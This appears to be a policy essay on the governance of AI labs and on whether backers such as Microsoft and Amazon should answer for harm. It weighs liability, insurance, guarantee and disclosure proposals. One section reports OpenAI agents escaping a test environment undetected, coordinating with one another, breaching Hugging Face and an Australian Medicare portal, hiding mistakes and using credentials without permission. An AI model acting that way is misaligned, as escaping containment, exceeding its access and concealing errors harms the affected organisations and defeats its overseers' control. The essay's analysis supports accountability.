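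OpenAI's nonprofit board used its greatest power when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within days. Although no investor could outvote the directors, they had no protection against the staff leaving to work for one.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors but does not approve individual releases. The trust chose Jay Kreps, then head of the software company Confluent, as a director in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both were experienced executives rather than safety specialists. Choosing directors in a calm year is also a poor test of the trust, which exists for times when safety and investors' interests clearly conflict.

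Skeptics have focused on the trust's legal basis. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish how large. Because the founders hold most of the shareholder votes, outside investors would struggle to make such a change without them. The trust is therefore probably a better defense against Amazon than against Anthropic's own management.

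The same is true of the Foundation. Both bodies can stop an investor from choosing a lab's leaders, but the lab still needs money and computing power, and its managers may rush a launch even if no one outside tells them to. An independent director can resist that only if they know about the launch in time and are willing to vote against colleagues.

### Who answered for OpenAI's agent incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. OpenAI acknowledged that month that its models were responsible. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the agents escaped undetected and coordinated with one another, and OpenAI disclosed several other incidents only afterwards.

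In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026) describes a formal process that OpenAI introduced in September for investigating and publishing behavior it considers unexpected or concerning. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Many companies would volunteer less, but OpenAI decides which cases are concerning enough to publish,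 and outsiders have limited means of checking. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety, but the pilot program appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Public authorities responded quickly, and they went to the labs.

| Inquiry in 2026 | Companies it addressed |
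|---|---|
| US Senate investigation, September | OpenAI |
| California attorney general's investigation, September | OpenAI |
| UK parliamentary hearing on AI safety, September | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta |
| FTC demands for documents, October | OpenAI and Anthropic |

*Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the Senate opened its investigation after the Hugging Face breach. The FTC asked about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards as part of a broader consumer protection inquiry. *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the British Parliament summoned the two companies. Google DeepMind was included as a lab because it trains its own models. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon was named in any of the three cases.

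Microsoft had to defend itself in court in 2026, but over older events, in a lawsuit Musk had filed in 2024 (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). On the wider danger, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called in October for global rules that would include emergency shutdown mechanisms and mandatory incident reports (Sunil, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith calls for global AI safety rules*, 2026).

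On the facts known so far, the authorities chose the right company. OpenAI trained and ran the agents, could have contained them, and can afford to pay for the damage. Responsibility would seem to have been shifted away from a backer only if that backer had known of the danger or contributed to it, for instance by pressing for faster results. A backer whose servers ran the agents might also have been able to spot the unusual traffic before Hugging Face or the Australian government. Nothing public shows that Microsoft or any other backer knew of the danger or contributed to it, but inquiries that question only the labs are unlikely to find out.

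### Why the record cannot settle the question

To know whether partnerships make labs more or less careful, we would need to know what the same labs would have done without partners. Only two leading US labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, have had large arm's-length backers for years. Three of their rivals, Google, Meta and xAI, train models inside larger corporate groups. If all five could be ranked by how careful they are, and ownership made no difference, the two labs with backers would still take the top two places one time in ten by chance, so even that result would be weak evidence that partnerships matter.

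There is no agreed measure for ranking safety records. Counting disclosed incidents would penalize OpenAI for publishing its own and reward a lab that kept quiet. At the Musk trial, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell accepted, under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, that the company's approach to safety was better than xAI's, but she called this a "speculative opinion".

Comparing one lab's record over time also reveals little about how a partnership affects safety. Microsoft's hold on OpenAI loosened in October 2025 and again in April 2026, and the worst agent incidents followed within months. But OpenAI's agents also became far more capable in that period, and so better able to break out of a test. Incidents might therefore have increased under any contract, even if OpenAI had been as careful as before.

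The contracts themselves are mostly secret, which makes it hard to test even a narrow claim about one launch. Some fairly modest disclosures would help:

- whether the Deployment Safety Board still meets, which models it has reviewed, and whether either company has ever released one without its approval
- any right a backer has to approve, delay or hurry a release, including whether Microsoft's reported veto over "merge and assist" still exists
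- whether Microsoft, Amazon and Google test partners' models before selling them, and what happens when a model fails
- how often OpenAI's safety committee has delayed or stopped a release
- for each serious incident, whose servers the model was running on and when each backer learned of it.

The companies could publish most of this without giving away how they train their models. The record of delayed releases would be especially useful, because the known cases come mainly from leaks and lawsuits, which are more likely to reveal a skipped review than one that worked.

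## Proposals for holding backers responsible

Lawmakers can decide who should pay for a model's harm before they know whether partnerships make labs more careful. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. But courts have few precedents for deciding whether a lab or its customer should pay for harm from a rogue AI agent. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

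Both efforts mainly address labs and their customers. Holding backers responsible would require broader rules. Some of these exist as bills or academic proposals, while others so far exist only in other fields, such as banking.

### Affiliate tests that count contracts

Laws in California and New York add an affiliate's revenue to a lab's but do not define the control that makes a company an affiliate. Lawmakers could adopt a wider test that treats a backer as an affiliate if its contract lets it veto the lab's budget or launches. They could also give the backer its own duties, which neither state's law does.

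US bank regulators already consider contracts when deciding whether an investor controls a bank. Under rules from 2020, the Federal Reserve presumes that an investor with at least 5% of any class of a bank's voting shares controls the bank if it also has a contractual right that significantly restricts the bank's decisions, or if business between the two makes up at least a tenth of the bank's revenue or expenses. The investor can try to rebut the presumption. These rules would not cover an investor like Amazon, which has no votes in Anthropic, so a similar rule for AI companies would have to drop the voting requirement.

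Without that requirement, the test could become too vague. Every large cloud contract influences a lab to some extent, and a lab might not know whether its supplier was an affiliate until a court decided. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by listing the rights that make a supplier an affiliate, such as a veto over launches, and excluding ordinary purchase commitments.

A test based on spending can avoid the question of who controls a lab. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte, would cover a frontier lab if it and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The lab would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. A lab that spent $1.2 billion of its backer's money could be covered even if the backer had no control over it. But a lab with nothing on sale would not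 be covered, however much it spent, unless it had an affiliate with enough revenue.

### Regulating the whole company

Most AI laws cover a company because it trained a particularly large model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes instead to cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing broadly capable AI. The company's duties would extend to everything risky it does. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that rules about individual models would not address a lab's failure to protect a dangerous technical secret or to notice a saboteur on its staff. US law treats many financial firms this way, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky.

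This rule would not cover a pure investor, because buying shares in a lab is not AI development. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google also develop their own models, so regulators could examine how each stores a partner's weights or uses its licensed copy of the partner's model. That would fill a gap in the EU's rules, under which a backer could retrain its copy of Heron without clearly becoming a provider.

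Companies might try to stay below the $1 billion threshold by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. This reply works less well for partnerships. If a lab and its backer each spent $600 million on the same model, neither would pass the threshold, and a common-control test would not combine their spending unless the backer controlled the lab.

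### Liability shared along the supply chain

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) is a model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. If a defective frontier model hurts someone, every developer, distributor and deployer whose conduct was a direct enough cause of the harm would be jointly and severally liable. The victim could collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company could then recover the others' shares.

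Suppose a court awards $5 million to the family of the child whom Mina told to mix two cleaning products. The court puts 70% of the responsibility on the lab, 25% on the app company and 5% on the cloud company. The family could collect the full $5 million from the cloud company, which could then claim $3.5 million from the lab and $1.25 million from the app company. If the app company were bankrupt, the other companies would cover its share. The bill would also cancel any contract that made the app company reimburse the lab.

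The bill does not treat a "passive investor, lender, licensor" as a developer unless it has day-to-day authority over developing, training, evaluating or releasing models. But it does count a company that hosts or resells someone else's model as a distributor. Amazon would therefore not be liable merely for owning shares in Anthropic, but it could be liable for offering Claude on its cloud.

Eric Goldman's worry that labs would stop supplying outside developers also applies here, and a cloud company with hundreds of models can't test each one for every use. The bill limits this risk by requiring a close causal link between a company's conduct and the harm. Its treatment of investors is harder to defend, because a backer that took charge of a lab's safety tests could become liable as a developer, while one that ignored safety would keep its exemption.

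For the worst accidents, the same group would make fewer companies liable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) covers events such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Developers would have to pay even if they had been careful. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) justifies this by arguing that victims can't prove fault when the lab holds the evidence. The bill exempts resellers, and it also exempts cloud companies that do not shape the model. Victims could still sue these companies under other laws, but they couldn't use the bill's easier claim against them, even though accidents this large are the ones a lab is least likely to have enough money to cover.

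A similar proposal is before Congress. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a bill that would make developers and deployers jointly liable when both contributed to a harm, and would stop companies from enforcing contracts that unreasonably limit their liability.

### Shareholders who pay in proportion to their stake

Under Hansmann and Kraakman's rule, shareholders would cover unpaid injury claims in proportion to their holdings. If Anthropic left $100 billion of damages unpaid, Amazon would owe $14.6 billion and Google $13.4 billion, even though neither has a vote.

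LoPucki describes a proposal by another law professor, Nina Mendelson, to make only controlling shareholders liable, which would avoid collecting from thousands of scattered shareholders. Under that proposal, Amazon and Google would not be liable at all. LoPucki's own version would base liability on actual control and require controllers anywhere in the world to accept the authority of US courts before doing business in the country. The United States could then exclude those who did not pay.

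None of these versions works well for a license-and-hire deal. Google held no shares in Character.AI after the 2024 deal, and investors who had sold their shares before anyone expected claims would generally owe nothing.

A more modest rule than unlimited liability might work better. Hansmann and Kraakman explain that when a company dissolves, its victims can claim from shareholders up to the amount the shareholders received in the liquidation. This liability commonly lasts three to five years. Character.AI did not dissolve, so its payout fell outside that rule. A legislature could extend the rule to any company that licenses its main technology, loses its key staff and pays most of the proceeds to shareholders. No investor would have to return more than it had received, so the rule should worry investors much less than unlimited liability would.

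### Compulsory insurance and industry pools

Nuclear power is the best-known precedent for insuring against a disaster that one company could not pay for. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a US nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private insurance, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors share the excess. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the limit at about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or roughly $15 billion in total. If that money runs out, Congress decides whether to provide more.

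The first layer worked reasonably well after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when insurers immediately advanced living expenses to evacuated families, as ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents* recounts. The industry pool has never had to pay, so nobody knows how well it would handle a catastrophe. It would have been too small for the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar system for frontier AI. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a cap and would have to carry insurance. A cap well above a company's own wealth would discourage recklessness more than the current limit, which is what the company can pay before going bankrupt.

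The developer's liability would also be exclusive, so victims could not sue anyone else, including a backer. The backer would contribute only indirectly, if its money helped pay the developer's premiums. This is a reasonable trade if the insurance covers the whole loss. For losses above the cap, though, it protects the backer at the victims' expense.

Insurers would also have to agree on what counts as an "AI incident", a problem that *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises. People know when a reactor has melted down and who runs it, but they may never find out whether a criminal used Heron, another model or no model at all to plan a cyberattack.

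In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) adapts the idea of an industry pool. If a lab could not pay in full for a catastrophe, all other frontier AI companies would cover the rest, and the riskier ones would pay more. Google and Microsoft would contribute because they develop frontier models, whether or not they had invested in the lab.

Such a pool might make a lab careless, since its rivals would pay for part of its mistakes. Friedman would reduce this risk by making the lab use up its own money first. He also argues that the public bears the same risk today, whereas rivals would have a reason to watch each other. But labs hide their methods from competitors, so a rival might have to pay for dangers it could not have seen. A backer with access to the lab's test results could do more to guard against them.

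Insurance could be simpler for smaller harms. A law could require the maker of Mina to carry $5 million of cover, just as drivers must insure their cars. It could also require a startup in a license-and-hire deal to buy long-lasting cover before it pays its shareholders. Character.AI could easily have afforded this from the $2.7 billion Google paid.

### Guarantees from backers

Governments could instead require a backer to promise to pay if the lab can't. They have tried both vague and enforceable versions of this promise in banking.

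The Federal Reserve's "source of strength" doctrine is a vague way of holding backers responsible. In its policy statement *Unsound Banking Practices*, the Federal Reserve expects a bank's parent company to "stand ready to use available resources" to support the bank in bad times. Levitin, in *Samson's Toupeé*, calls the doctrine "more aspirational than actual" because it has never clearly made parents liable. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, recovered nothing identifiable under it from the parents of the largest banks that failed in the 2008 crisis. Congress later wrote the doctrine into law, but the Federal Reserve has not issued the rules needed to apply it.

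The enforceable promise dates from 1989, when Congress let the FDIC charge a failed bank's losses to other banks in the same group. *Are Bank Holding Companies a Source of Strength to Their Banking Subsidiaries?* (Ashcraft, 2004) found that banks in groups with several banks were significantly safer than independent banks. They were also safer than banks whose parent owned no other bank that the FDIC could charge. Troubled banks were more likely to receive new capital if they belonged to a group with several banks. The version published in 2008 adds that these banks were less likely to fail within a year and that the benefits of membership had grown considerably since the reforms.

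These groups may have differed in other ways, such as having better managers. Still, the contrast with the 2008 failures suggests that a guarantee needs a fixed amount and someone with the power to collect it.

An AI law could require any company with a large stake in a lab, or a license to its weights, to guarantee the first $5 billion of unpaid injury claims. Backers might object to insuring a business they do not run, but they could price a capped guarantee. If the chance of having to pay in a given year were 0.5%, the guarantee would cost at most $25 million a year on average, which is small beside the billions that Amazon and Google have invested. The legal form is familiar, since Amazon has already guaranteed its subsidiary's promise to buy OpenAI shares.

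### Publishing the safety terms of partnerships

Insurance and guarantees pay people after an accident. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability after the fact is inadequate on its own, and partly perverse, because society relies on labs to discover the dangers of their models. He wants government or neutral experts to check beforehand that labs are investigating those dangers properly. Such experts would also need to know what a lab has promised its backers.

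A disclosure rule could require partners to publish any contract term that lets a backer approve, delay or speed up a release, as well as terms on access to weights, testing duties, funding conditions and promises to pay each other's legal costs. US securities law already makes listed companies file important contracts, but Anthropic was able to redact the revenue targets in its own.

Companies would object that publishing their contracts exposes trade secrets, and they might replace written terms with unwritten agreements. A regulator could better protect trade secrets by reading the full contract and publishing only a summary. The auditors in the FRONTIER Act could do this, since the bill bars a lab from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. Unwritten agreements would be harder to detect, but also harder for a backer to enforce.

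### Protecting backers that supervise

A backer that helps with safety may become easier to sue, so lawmakers could promise that supervising a lab in good faith will not by itself make the backer liable. Congress gave lenders similar protection in 1996, letting them inspect a borrower's site and demand a cleanup without becoming responsible for the pollution. But the law also protected lenders that did nothing, and Bellon found that pollution rose afterwards.

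Protection from liability works best as an exception to a rule that would otherwise make the backer pay, because protection alone gives a backer little reason to act. In the earlier invented example, $20 million of supervision saved only $2.5 million for a backer that courts would rarely hold liable either way. Suppose instead that the chance of being held liable was 60% for a backer that stayed away and 5% for one that supervised properly. The same $20 million would then reduce the backer's expected liability from $60 million to $2.5 million, a saving of $57.5 million.

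A backer might gain protection from liability just by producing paperwork. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes a bill, SB 3444, that would shield a lab from liability for catastrophes it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A lab could meet these conditions with a poor protocol. A stricter law would protect a backer only if it had paid for independent tests, passed on the results and objected in writing to a dangerous launch.

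### The proposals in three situations

The table applies each proposal to Character.AI after Google's deal, to Anthropic with Amazon as its backer, and to Mina running on Heron. The test in each case is whether the proposal would help victims get paid or give a company with influence more reason to prevent harm.

| Proposal | Startup left behind (Character.AI) | Rich lab with a minority backer (Anthropic) | Model resold under another name (Mina) |
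|---|---|---|---|
| Wider affiliate test | Little help, since Google has no continuing say | Little change for the lab, but could give Amazon duties | Little help, since the companies are independent |
| Regulating whole companies | Covers what Google does with the technology, not the old app | Covers the lab, and Amazon's own handling of Claude | Covers the lab if it spends enough, not the app company |
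| Shared liability | Helps only if Google helped build or supply the harmful product | Covers Amazon as a seller of Claude, not as an investor | Helps a lot, because the lab and cloud company may have to pay |
| Shareholder liability | Weak, unless it covers past payouts | Helps if the harm exceeds what the lab can pay | Only the app company's own shareholders pay |
| Compulsory insurance | Helps a lot if cover continues after the deal | Helps up to the policy limit | Helps a lot with ordinary injuries |
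| Guarantee from the backer | Helps if the deal cannot close without one | Helps in a very large accident | Helps if the lab or its backer must cover products built on Heron |
| Published safety terms | Warns users and regulators, but pays nobody | Reveals whether Amazon can hurry or delay a launch | Reveals who must test Heron and who pays |
| Protection for supervisors | No help, since nobody outside supervises the app | Helps if Amazon would otherwise be liable | Could encourage the lab to monitor Mina |

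No proposal works well in all three situations. Insurance comes closest, but a policy large enough for Mina would make no difference in a catastrophe at a leading lab. Shared liability suits resold models, where several companies helped to make or sell the product, but it does less to hold a firm responsible if it licensed a startup's technology and left.

### What the reforms could cost

The most obvious drawback of holding backers responsible is that small labs would raise less money. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that capping nuclear operators' liability helped encourage private investment, which suggests that investors worry about unlimited losses. Amazon might accept a $5 billion guarantee, but a $500 million venture capital fund could not provide one. Lawmakers could exempt small investors, but some backers would then keep their stakes just below the threshold.

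Reform could also concentrate the industry. Insurance that cost the maker of Mina $800,000 a year would take a tenth of its revenue but would be a negligible expense for a large rival. Labs might also decide to supply only customers that could pay their share of a judgment. But the present rules also distort competition. LoPucki points out that limited liability puts businesses that insure properly at a disadvantage, because competitors that don't insure have lower costs.

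A backer that must pay for a lab's accidents may want to run the lab. A full takeover could benefit injured people, since one rich company would control the model and be responsible for it. But an independent lab can object to its partner's plans, as OpenAI reportedly did before Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, and a subsidiary has less freedom to do so. A capped guarantee gives the backer less reason to take over than unlimited liability does.

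Shared responsibility can also leave each company assuming that another has run the safety tests. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring the lab to run the tests and the backer to pay only if the lab cannot. The backer would still have a reason to ask whether the lab had run the tests.

Companies may also rearrange their business to escape new rules. Hansmann and Kraakman report that after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil, to protect itself from liability for spills. Similarly, if the law made an AI lab's shareholders liable but not its licensees, a large firm could give up its stake, keep its license and hire the lab's best researchers.
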